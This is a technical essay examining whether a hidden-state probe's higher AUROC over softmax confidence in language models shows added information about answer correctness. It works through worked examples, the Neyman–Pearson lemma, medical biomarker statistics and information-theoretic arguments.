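# Does a probe that beats softmax confidence on AUROC show that hidden states hold extra information about correctness?

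## The comparison and the conclusion drawn from it

Large language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so researchers look for a score that tells them apart. One such score is softmax confidence, which is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its answer. Another comes from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states (the vectors it computes on the way to its output) to predict whether the answer is right. Researchers often compare the two by AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. When the probe has the higher AUROC, they usually conclude that the hidden states contain information about correctness that the model's confidence lacks. That may well be true in a given case, but the conclusion needs several premises besides the AUROC figures.

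### One question, two scores

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave language models thousands of multiple-choice questions. One question is how nitrogen can pass directly from the atmosphere to the lithosphere, the Earth's rocky outer shell. The options are (A) lightning, (B) cellular respiration, (C) air pollution and (D) condensation, and the right answer is A. A grader, here a program that checks the model's letter against an answer key, sets the correctness label to 1 if the model replies "A" and to 0 if it replies "C".

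A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or, in this case, a letter. Before each token it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y; x))}{\sum_{z} \exp(L(z; x))}$$

Here x is the text so far and L(y; x) is the logit of token y. If the letters A to D have logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, and every other token has a negligible exponential, the four exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1. They sum to 65.7, so the softmax confidence is the probability of A, about 0.83. For an answer several tokens long, researchers have to combine the token probabilities into one number, for instance by averaging their logarithms.

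The model computes its logits through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer receives a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes on a changed version. That vector is the hidden state at that layer and position. After the last layer, a linear step converts the hidden state into logits. Softmax confidence is therefore a single number computed from the final hidden state, so it is unsurprising that a classifier that uses the whole vector can sometimes predict correctness better.

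The classifier is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit the correctness labels on a set of answered questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the standard reason for using a linear probe, which is that the probe should read what a state encodes and not learn the task by itself. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also tried non-linear probes and found that the linear ones performed best. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) lists more elaborate probes that pool hidden states across all layers, read every generated token in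 sequence or combine the states of several models.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few thousand labels, so its score on the training questions means little. Researchers therefore test it on questions held out of training. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the questions into five parts, train a probe on four and score the fifth, then repeat until every answer has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this with 3,000 trials from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. All rows of data built from the same question must stay on the same side of the split. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes an earlier paper on the same model that built several rows from each source item and then split the rows at random. Rows from the same item ended up in both the training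 and test sets, which made the results too high.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) went beyond multiple choice, the easiest case, and asked six open models free-form questions, such as what year Thabo Mbeki was born. They read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, then graded the model's answer against a reference. Their probe was even simpler than logistic regression. They subtracted the average hidden state of the wrongly answered questions from that of the rightly answered ones, and scored each new question by how far its hidden state lay along the resulting direction. The probe performed robustly with as few as 160 labelled examples.

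### AUROC by hand

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

| Answer | Correctness label | Softmax confidence | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
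| 6 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Three correct and three wrong answers make nine pairs. By softmax confidence, answer 1 ranks above all three wrong answers, for 3 points. Answer 2 ties with answer 4 and ranks above the other two, for 2.5. Answer 3 ranks above only answer 6, for 1. The total is 6.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.72. By probe score, answers 1 and 2 rank above all three wrong answers, and answer 3 ranks above all but answer 5. The total is 8 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.89. The probe's AUROC is 0.17 higher, which in a sample this small is a difference of one and a half pairs.

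AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every softmax confidence in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.72. Plaut and colleagues give the example of an imaginary model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its confidence is badly off as a probability, since answers at 0.8 are never correct. Calibration is a separate property, which would require 80% of the answers at 0.8 to be right.

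AUROC also doesn't reward a detector for labeling every answer "correct", as accuracy can. If a model answers 95% of its questions correctly, such a detector is 95% accurate but useless. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) preferred AUROC to accuracy for this reason in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

### Softmax confidence as an error detector

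The idea of declining to answer when the top probability is low predates language models. Plaut and colleagues trace it to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on pattern recognition. Hendrycks and Gimpel made the top softmax probability a standard baseline for neural networks. It separated right from wrong classifications with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.87 on a harder image set with 100 classes and 0.82 on the sentiment of film reviews. But it was misleading as an estimate of the chance that an answer was right. The digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, and a digit classifier fed random noise still produced a probability of 91%.

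They also found that a detector with access to a network's internal representations could beat softmax. An extra module trained on those representations reached an average AUROC of 0.97 at detecting distorted speech recordings, compared with 0.80 for softmax, though this task was to spot unusual inputs rather than wrong answers. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the softmax score as a general-purpose baseline that was hard to beat.

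In 2024, Plaut and colleagues studied the same question in 14 chat models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, using five multiple-choice datasets and two phrasings of the prompt. Most models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated (the correlation was −0.21, indistinguishable from zero). However, confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones better in the more accurate models. Average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, close to guessing, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, and its correlation with accuracy across models was 0.83. Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose a confidence threshold below which a model should abstain, and abstaining this way raised most models' scores when wrong answers were penalised.

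Softmax confidence predicted correctness poorly on the weakest of those models and well on the best, so a probe's large win on a small model may be due more to the weak baseline than to the probe. The strength of the baseline also depends on the dataset. On WinoGrande, a set of deliberately tricky pronoun puzzles, the average AUROC of softmax confidence was only 0.58, although the models' accuracy there was ordinary.

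### Why the comparison matters

One practical reason is that companies that sell access to their models rarely offer hidden states. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) calls methods that use hidden states white-box, methods that use shallow signals such as the final logits grey-box, and methods that use only the output text black-box. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returned the log-probability of each output token along with up to five likely alternatives, which is enough to compute a softmax confidence but not to train a probe. According to *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), most commercial interfaces provide neither log-probabilities nor hidden states. An outside user loses nothing by not having hidden states if they add nothing to the output probabilities. If they add a lot, there is a case for getting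 access to them, or for a workaround like the one in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which trains the model on a probe's scores so that it states a better-calibrated confidence in words.

The other reason concerns what language models know. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens by asking whether a model that asserts that Sydney is the capital of Australia knows that this is wrong. If a probe detects the falsehood while the output looks confident, the model seems to know. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes such claims as now common. Its examples include Orgad and colleagues, who reported that models sometimes encode a correct answer while generating a wrong one, and Gekhman and colleagues, who measured a 40% relative gap between internal and external knowledge on factual questions. The size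 of the probes' advantage varies. Cho and colleagues found that probes far outperformed output-based scores on questions built around popular misconceptions but only tied with them on standard question answering.

### The inference, premise by premise

Kirin's headline result shows the form of the argument. From the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer, a probe predicted the correctness label with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence. To get from two such numbers to the usual conclusion, one needs something like this:

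1. A higher AUROC implies added information. The probe's score says something about correctness even to a person who already has the softmax confidence.
2. The score in the comparison represents the model's confidence.
3. The extra signal concerns the correctness of this answer, and not the difficulty of the question, the visible text or the quirks of the grader.
4. The measured gap is not an artefact of sampling or selection.

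**Conclusion:** the hidden states carry information about correctness that the model's confidence lacks.

Premise 1 is a mathematical claim. AUROC is computed for each score separately, whereas the probe adds information only if its score helps predict correctness when softmax confidence is already known. Inferring added information from a higher AUROC therefore needs a separate argument.

Premise 2 can fail badly. Villuri and colleagues asked a small model to judge 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and it answered YES every time. A probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.96. The logit margin, which is the model's logit for YES minus its logit for NO, reached 0.89 with no probe and no training. Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the output logits, although the YES answers alone did not show it.

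The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used eleven features of the visible reasoning, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking. The probe scored 0.81 on both a 4-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model, while the text classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77. The small gap suggests that the hidden states hold little information that the visible text lacks, though adding the probe's score to the text classifier improved it. By contrast, in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), word frequencies and lengths predicted the correctness of a model's second answer with an AUROC of only 0.585, and added nothing to a baseline of behavioural measures. The second paper's text features are cruder and may miss more, so the two results do not contradict each other.

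As for premise 4, the error bars can be wide. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe that predicted sensitivity to misleading shortcuts in physics questions, rather than correctness, led a fitted entropy score (a measure of how spread out the output probabilities are) by 0.033. With 135 families of questions, the 95% interval ran from −0.074 to 0.141. Trying every layer and reporting the best one can also inflate the probe's score, because a layer may score well by chance. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports the maximum across layers and acknowledges that the choice was not checked on further held-out data. The effect can be small, though, and when Villuri and colleagues chose the layer using only the training data, their AUROC changed by no more than 0.001.

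### A weak and a strong reading

Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that some function of the hidden states predicts correctness better than softmax confidence alone. That would be useful to anyone who wants to filter out bad answers, but it implies nothing about what the model does with the signal. Kirin claims only the weak reading, and writes that nothing in the results shows that the model itself uses the information.

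The strong reading is that the model has internal knowledge of its own errors. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) comes close to this; its summary is that the answer is inside but not said. On 80 questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, a linear probe recovered the right answer with at least 96.9% accuracy in each of eight models, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write of a "genuine, transferable signal of self-competence", but their baselines were the confidence the models stated in words and classifiers trained on the question text, so their experiment does not test whether a probe beats softmax confidence.

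The weak reading can be true even if the strong one is false. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the correct result of a sum from hidden states even when the model got it wrong. The paper raises the possibility that the probe picks up the operands and learns to do the arithmetic itself, in which case the knowledge would be in the probe rather than the model. It considers this less plausible than the hidden states containing a noisy, partial result that the model fails to decode, but the probe would have a high AUROC either way.

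Success at detecting supplied falsehoods does not establish that a probe can detect a model's own consistent mistakes, which are the cases where internal knowledge of error would matter most. Cho and colleagues, whose probes did so well on misconceptions, gave their models ready-made right and wrong answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* scored answers that the models had produced themselves, and its probe failed to detect wrong answers that a model gave consistently. The experiments differ in other respects too, so the contrast is only suggestive.

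## What a higher AUROC implies about information

Premise 1 is that a probe with a higher AUROC than softmax confidence must add information about correctness to it. With unlimited data, and so no sampling error, this is true if the model's accuracy never falls as its confidence rises. If accuracy does fall somewhere, a probe can have a much higher AUROC than confidence without adding any information. A probe with a lower AUROC may still add information, so a lower AUROC is no evidence that the hidden states lack extra information.

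Write S for the softmax confidence, P for the probe's score and Y for the correctness label. The probe adds no information when

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid S, P) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid S)$$

Suppose 80% of the answers that a model gave with confidence 0.9 are right. If the equation holds, 80% are right both among those with a high probe score and among those with a low one. In statistical terms, P and Y are independent given S. Much of the best work on this subject comes from medicine, where researchers ask whether a new blood test improves on an existing risk score. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) uses the same definition: a new marker can add information only if it is associated with the disease among patients with the same values of the established predictors.

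### Why recalibration does not help

Uniform overconfidence in the model cannot explain a probe's higher AUROC, because replacing each confidence with the true accuracy at that level would keep every pair of answers in the same order and leave the AUROC unchanged. The same is true of any increasing transformation of a score, a rule that Bansal and Pepe (2011) rely on in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*.

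A probe can beat confidence on AUROC when the model's overconfidence varies between kinds of question. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.9 to all its history and chemistry answers, but gets 90% of the history answers and 50% of the chemistry answers right. A probe that detects the topic can then rank the answers better than confidence can. By the definition above, this counts as added information, though that information may be only the topic of the question.

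Training the baseline on correctness labels, as the probe was trained, does little to make the comparison fairer. A logistic regression with S as its only input produces σ(aS + b), which has the same order as S if a is positive, and therefore the same AUROC. If a is negative, the order reverses, and an AUROC of 0.45 becomes 0.55. If a is zero, all the scores tie. Training can therefore change the baseline's AUROC only through the sign of a, while the probe has thousands of weights to fit to the labels.

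Temperature scaling, a recalibration method that divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, can change how questions rank by top probability, but only when there are more than two possible tokens. Suppose that on one question the two leading tokens have probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, and on another the leading token has 0.55 and 45 others have 0.01 each. Dividing the logits by 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The top probability becomes 0.69 on the first question and 0.985 on the second, so the second question now ranks above the first.

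Rounding can also give a probe an advantage. The 16-bit number format bfloat16 has no value between about 0.996 and 1. If a program stores confidence in that format, a token that leads its only rival by 8 logits and one that leads by 20 both get confidence 1, and a probe can reach a higher AUROC by breaking such ties.

### When a win does imply added information

Suppose that P adds no information about correctness once S is known. Then among answers with confidence s, the probe's scores have the same distribution for right answers as for wrong ones. We could therefore imitate the probe without hidden states by drawing each answer's score at random from the distribution for its confidence. This imitation would have exactly the same AUROC as the real probe. To bound the probe's AUROC, it is therefore enough to find the highest AUROC possible from ranking answers on S, with random draws allowed.

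Let c(s) be the share of all correct answers that have confidence s, and w(s) the share of all wrong answers that do. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, and consider two confidence levels s and t. The correct answer is at s and the wrong one at t with probability c(s)w(t), and the reverse happens with probability c(t)w(s). If a ranking puts the answer at s above the answer at t with probability q, counting a tie as half, these two cases contribute

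$$q\,c(s)\,w(t) + (1-q)\,c(t)\,w(s)$$

to the AUROC. This is a straight line in q, so the best choice is at one end. It is q = 1 if c(s)/w(s) is greater than c(t)/w(t), and q = 0 if it is smaller. Pairs at the same level contribute half a point each whatever we do. The best ranking therefore sorts the levels by c/w, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. If r(s) is the accuracy at confidence s and π is the overall accuracy,

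$$\frac{c(s)}{w(s)} = \frac{r(s)}{1 - r(s)} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The last factor is the same at every level, so sorting by likelihood ratio is the same as sorting by accuracy.

This is a special case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which concerns the ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC. To draw the curve, we accept every answer that scores above a threshold and plot the share of correct answers accepted (the true positive rate, TPR) against the share of wrong answers accepted (the false positive rate, FPR), repeating this for every threshold. According to the lemma, no rule based on S can accept a larger share of correct answers than a rule that accepts wherever the likelihood ratio is high enough, if both accept the same share of wrong ones.

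The proof takes a few lines. Let a(s) be the probability that a rule accepts an answer with confidence s. For any positive number η,

$$\text{TPR} - \eta\,\text{FPR} = \sum_s a(s)\,[c(s) - \eta\,w(s)]$$

The sum is largest if the rule accepts exactly when c(s)/w(s) exceeds η. A rival rule with the same false positive rate and a higher true positive rate would have a larger sum, which is impossible. With only a few discrete levels, the rule may have to accept at random when the ratio equals η to reach a given false positive rate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, proves the lemma for randomised rules, so the result covers our imitation probe. The ROC curve of a probe that adds no information must therefore lie on or below the curve for r(S), so its AUROC cannot be larger.

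If accuracy also never falls as confidence rises, sorting by S already sorts by accuracy. Two confidence levels with equal accuracy can go in either order, because the two products in the first formula are equal and q drops out. Under this condition, a probe can have a higher AUROC than S only if it adds information about correctness beyond what S provides.

The conclusion applies only to the S in the comparison. If S is the top token's probability, the missing information could be in the second token's probability, which is available without the hidden states. We can drop the condition on accuracy by replacing S with r(S), the accuracy at each level of confidence. If the probe has a higher AUROC than r(S), it adds information, whatever the shape of r.

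### A win with nothing new

To see how much the condition matters, take 300 answers at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Correct | Wrong | Position by confidence | Position by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 50 | 50 | 3 | 3 |

The 200 correct and 100 wrong answers form 20,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A pair scores one point if the correct answer has higher confidence and half a point if the two tie. Each of the 60 correct answers at the top confidence level ranks above 60 wrong ones and ties with 40, which gives it 80 points and the group 4,800. Each of the 90 at the middle level ranks above 50 and ties with 10, for a group total of 4,950. Each of the 50 at the bottom level ties with 50, for a group total of 1,250. The three groups score 11,000 of the 20,000 possible points, so the AUROC is 0.55.

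If we rank the confidence levels by accuracy instead, the 90 correct answers in the middle level each rank above 90 wrong ones and tie with 10, which gives 8,550 points. The 60 high-confidence correct answers now contribute 4,200 points, and the low-confidence ones still contribute 1,250. The total is 14,000, an AUROC of 0.70. A probe that scored middle confidence 3, high 2 and low 1 would therefore beat softmax confidence by 0.15, even though its score can be worked out from the confidence alone.

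A model that has read a popular misconception thousands of times could be most confident where it is wrong, so on a dataset full of misconceptions, accuracy might drop at the highest confidence levels. This is a conjecture, but plotting accuracy against confidence would show whether it holds for a given dataset.

The ROC curve contains the same information. In the example it runs from (0, 0) through (0.40, 0.30) and (0.50, 0.75) to (1, 1), with the false positive rate first in each pair. Its three segments have slopes of 0.75, 4.5 and 0.5, which are the likelihood ratios at high, middle and low confidence. If the score sorted the levels correctly, the steepest segment would come first. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (Medlock and Oppenheim, 2020) proves that the ROC curve of a continuous score is the best obtainable from that score if and only if it is concave, which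 means it never gets steeper from left to right. The paper also shows that a curve that isn't concave can be repaired by cutting it into segments and joining them end to end, steepest first. In the example, the repaired curve passes through (0.10, 0.45) and (0.50, 0.75) and has an area of 0.70.

Their theorem assumes a continuous score, but *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) also defines the optimal curve for scores with finitely many values, like this one. Sacchetto and Gasparini complain that everybody writes that ROC curves should be concave but uses curves that are not. Some of that non-concavity is surely noise, because curves drawn from small samples are always jagged.

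Isotonic regression, a common method of recalibration, would achieve only half of the possible gain in AUROC. It fits the best step function that never falls, so it would merge the high and middle levels into one with an accuracy of 75%. The AUROC would rise to 0.625 because pairs that were in the wrong order are now tied. Equivalently, Medlock and Oppenheim point out that drawing a straight line across the dent in an ROC curve does not produce the optimal curve.

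An AUROC near 0.5 for confidence is therefore ambiguous. If a model got every answer of middling confidence right and all the others wrong, with equal numbers of wrong answers at high and low confidence, then confidence would have an AUROC of 0.50 even though it completely determined correctness. In Kirin's experiment with logic puzzles, token confidence scored barely above chance. If it was unrelated to correctness, the probe added a lot. But token confidence might also score near chance if it were informative in a way that thresholds cannot exploit, and we cannot rule that out from the two AUROC figures alone.

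### A losing probe that adds something

For the opposite case, suppose that confidence and the probe each give only a 1 or a 0. Confidence is 1 for 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The probe is 1 for 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Suppose also that the two are independent among the correct answers and among the wrong ones, so we can multiply the percentages.

| Confidence | Probe | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Accuracy if half of all answers are correct |
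|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48% | 8% | 86% |
| 1 | 0 | 32% | 12% | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 8% | 48% | 14% |

The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which makes 0.80 for confidence and 0.60 for the probe. The probe loses badly. To combine them as well as possible, we should rank answers by the chance of being correct given both signals, as *Combining several screening tests* shows with the Neyman–Pearson lemma for medical markers. That is the order of the rows in the table. A correct answer in the top row outranks 92% of the wrong answers and ties with 8%, for a score of 0.96, and the other rows work the same way:

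$$0.48(0.96) + 0.32(0.86) + 0.12(0.64) + 0.08(0.24) = 0.832$$

So the losing probe raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.832. Its contribution is clearer among the high-confidence answers, where the error rate is 14% when the probe outputs 1 and 27% when it outputs 0.

The usual comparison of a probe with confidence doesn't measure what the probe adds to confidence. Vickers and colleagues argue that medical markers should be tested by comparing a model that has the old markers with one that has both the old and the new. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about language models. For example, a hidden state might encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous. Since most words are unambiguous, a probe on this hidden state would predict parts of speech worse than a probe on the word alone, even though the hidden state contains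 exactly the information that the word lacks.

In their experiments on ELMo, an older language model, the measured gap between two layers depended on the method of comparison. When they subtracted the score for the word alone from the score for each layer alone, the result on coarse parts of speech was 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper. When they gave the probe both the word and the layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap.

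Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, prove that the comparison with and without the new marker has no blind spot in the population. Write r(S, P) for the accuracy given both scores. Its AUROC equals that of r(S) only if the probe adds nothing. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the curve for r(S, P) is nowhere below the curve for r(S), so if the areas are equal the curves must coincide. Since r(S, P) and r(S) have the same average, namely the overall accuracy, coinciding curves mean that the two have the same distribution and therefore the same variance. But r(S) is the average of r(S, P) over answers with the same confidence, which implies

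$$\text{Var}[r(S,P)] - \text{Var}[r(S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(S,P) - r(S))^2\big]$$

If the left side is zero, so is the right, and r(S, P) is the same as r(S) for practically every answer.

Even a probe with an AUROC of exactly 0.50 can improve predictions of correctness when combined with confidence. Suppose a model is equally accurate on two question formats, but its confidence runs 0.1 higher on one of them. A probe that detects only the format can't predict correctness by itself, but we can use it to subtract the extra 0.1, which ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more often.

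### Why the size of the gap is not the amount of information

In the worked examples, a gap of +0.15 came with no added information and a gap of −0.20 came with some. Bansal and Pepe's work on combining medical markers suggests that the size of the gap isn't even a rough guide to added information when confidence is well behaved.

They assume that each of two scores has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 among the sick and among the healthy, and that the two scores have the same correlation ρ in both groups. Translated to our case, confidence is on average higher by μ_S among correct answers than among wrong ones, and the probe's score is higher by μ_P. Accuracy rises steadily with confidence in this model, so the awkward case of the dented curve does not arise. The best combination of the two has

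$$\text{AUROC}(S,P) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mu_S^2 - 2\rho\,\mu_S\mu_P + \mu_P^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Bansal and Pepe fix the established marker at an AUROC of 0.70, roughly that of the protein CA-125 at detecting ovarian cancer two years before symptoms. Doing the same for softmax confidence gives these figures:

| Probe alone | Gap to confidence | Combined, ρ = 0 | Combined, ρ = 0.5 | Combined, ρ = 0.9 |
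|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

When the probe and confidence have the same AUROC, adding the probe can raise the AUROC by 0.07 or by almost nothing, depending on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the probe in the top row looks worthless but adds more than the probe that beats confidence by 0.10, because it measures most of the noise in the confidence score, which lets us remove it. At a correlation of 0.5, a probe with an AUROC of 0.60 adds almost nothing, while one with an AUROC of 0.50 adds 0.03. SISCR (2017), a biostatistics course at the University of Washington, teaches that a marker that performs better on its own does not necessarily add more value.

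A positive gap gives a lower limit on how much the probe can add to confidence. The best combination of the two must do at least as well as the probe alone, so if a probe beats a well-behaved confidence score by 0.10, adding it raises the AUROC by at least 0.10. The gain could be larger, but the gap doesn't show by how much.

Even when researchers make the right comparison and report how much AUROC rises when they add the probe to confidence, the rise is not a fixed measure of the probe's signal, because it depends on how good confidence already was. In the same model, suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.70 by itself and is uncorrelated with confidence among correct answers and among incorrect ones. The combination reaches an AUROC of 0.70 if confidence alone has 0.50, 0.77 if it has 0.70, and 0.92 if it has 0.90. The gain shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02, although a given probe score multiplies the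 odds of a correct answer by the same factor each time. So the probe's signal could be the same in two language models even if adding it raises AUROC by 0.20 in one and 0.02 in the other.

*Further insight into the incremental value of new markers* (2012) disputes that a measure of added value has to be independent of the baseline. This objection has some merit. If confidence already settles most answers, little uncertainty remains for any probe to remove, and a small gain in AUROC may be accurate. But because the gain depends on the baseline, gains on different models are not comparable as measures of how strong a signal their hidden states contain.

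In medicine, Cook (2018) writes in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* that many promising markers are strongly associated with cardiovascular disease yet do not meaningfully change the AUROC. Bansal and Pepe cite a calculation by Gail that adding seven genetic variants to the standard risk factors for breast cancer would raise the AUROC only from 0.607 to 0.632. Part of the reason is that AUROC depends only on ranks, averaged over every possible pair. A marker may greatly change the estimated risk for patients near a decision threshold while barely changing that average.

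Pepe and colleagues give an example in which a modest rise in AUROC came with a large practical benefit. Doctors diagnose a narrowed kidney artery with a risky invasive procedure, so they want to perform it only on patients who are likely to have the condition. In data on 284 patients, adding a blood test for creatinine to age, body mass index and a clinical sign raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82. At a threshold that caught 80% of the true cases, the share of unaffected patients sent for the procedure fell from 44% to 31%. Similarly, a probe that adds 0.04 to the AUROC of softmax confidence could spare many correct answers from needless review, or it could improve results only at thresholds that nobody uses.

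They do not accept that AUROC is inherently insensitive, however. They attribute much of that reputation to problems with testing in samples, where the DeLong test and other significance tests are faulty for nested models. Their theorem about the population partly supports them, since it shows that the AUROC of the best combination always rises if there is anything to add. But the theorem sets no minimum on the rise, so it does not resolve Cook's complaint about size. Pencina (2007) introduced two measures to supplement AUROC, but Cook warns that both can show an improvement for a marker with no added value, especially when the models are poorly calibrated.

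AUROC is related to information. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) shows that the area under the best possible ROC curve measures how far apart two distributions are. Here, that means how well one can tell a right answer from a wrong one, given the score of each. Other tasks would weigh the same evidence differently. Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer needs the probability that it is right, and a probe may add a lot to the estimate of that probability while adding little to the pairwise ranking.

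This applies to small gaps as well as large ones. Two scores with similar AUROCs can overlap almost entirely or hardly at all, as the table's zero-gap row shows. So the probe's narrow lead over visible text features in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* does not by itself show that the two capture much the same information.

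## What it means for a hidden state to carry information

The usual conclusion is about the hidden state itself, but a probe's score is only one summary of that state. Whether the state carries information that confidence lacks depends on what methods we allow for extracting it. With unlimited computing power, the answer is almost always yes, and we can work that out without an experiment. We do need an experiment if we allow only logistic regression, and the result then holds only under that restriction.

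### From hidden states to logits and back

Most current language models are decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it. The linear step that turns a decoder's final hidden state h into logits is a multiplication by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell = Wh, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(\ell)$$

Here ℓ is the list of logits, and h is the state after the model's last normalisation step, which rescales the vector to a standard size. So h determines every next-token probability and any confidence score S computed from them.

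Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, written H. If 80% of the answers at some level of confidence are right, our uncertainty about any one of them is 0.72 bits. Suppose the hidden state lets us divide these answers into two equal groups, with accuracies of 95% and 65%. The average uncertainty is now 0.61 bits, so the state has provided 0.11 bits that the confidence did not. The mutual information I(Y; h) is the total reduction in uncertainty about the correctness label Y from knowing h. Because h determines S,

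$$I(Y; h) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; h \mid S)$$

The last term is the added information, averaged over all levels of confidence, and it can't be negative. So the state always holds at least as much information about correctness, in Shannon's sense, as the confidence does. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that no calculation on a variable can increase the information it holds about something else. The two amounts are equal only if h adds nothing about correctness at any level of confidence, which is unlikely when h has thousands of numbers and S is one. So the claim that the state contains some information that the confidence lacks was nearly certain to be true before any experiment.

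The relation also runs in the other direction. If the vocabulary is larger than the number of entries in h, and W has full rank (meaning that no direction in h is lost in the multiplication), the full list of logits determines h. The probabilities are almost as good. As Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, explain, the softmax discards only a constant added to every logit. The differences between logits survive as log ratios of probabilities:

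$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_k} = (w_i - w_k)^{\top} h$$

where w_i is the row of W for token i. If h has d entries, d independent equations of this kind are enough to solve for it.

Suppose a model has two numbers in its hidden state and three tokens in its vocabulary, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The state (2, 1) produces logits of 2, 1 and 0, and probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The log of the ratio of the first probability to the third is 2, and the log of the ratio of the second to the third is 1, so we can recover the state from the probabilities.

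Real models have many more tokens in their vocabulary than entries in their hidden state, which makes the state recoverable. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the hidden state of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had 4,096 entries, with a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes the usual complaint that such a narrow state prevents the model from representing arbitrary next-token distributions.

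Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, tested this compression by reconstructing hidden prompts. They exactly recovered 27.0% of the prompts given to Llama 2 from the compressed output of a single step, compared with 26.6% for an older method that used the full distribution. They had to avoid sets of tokens whose rows in W are nearly linearly dependent, so they picked tokens at random and used 100 more than the theory requires.

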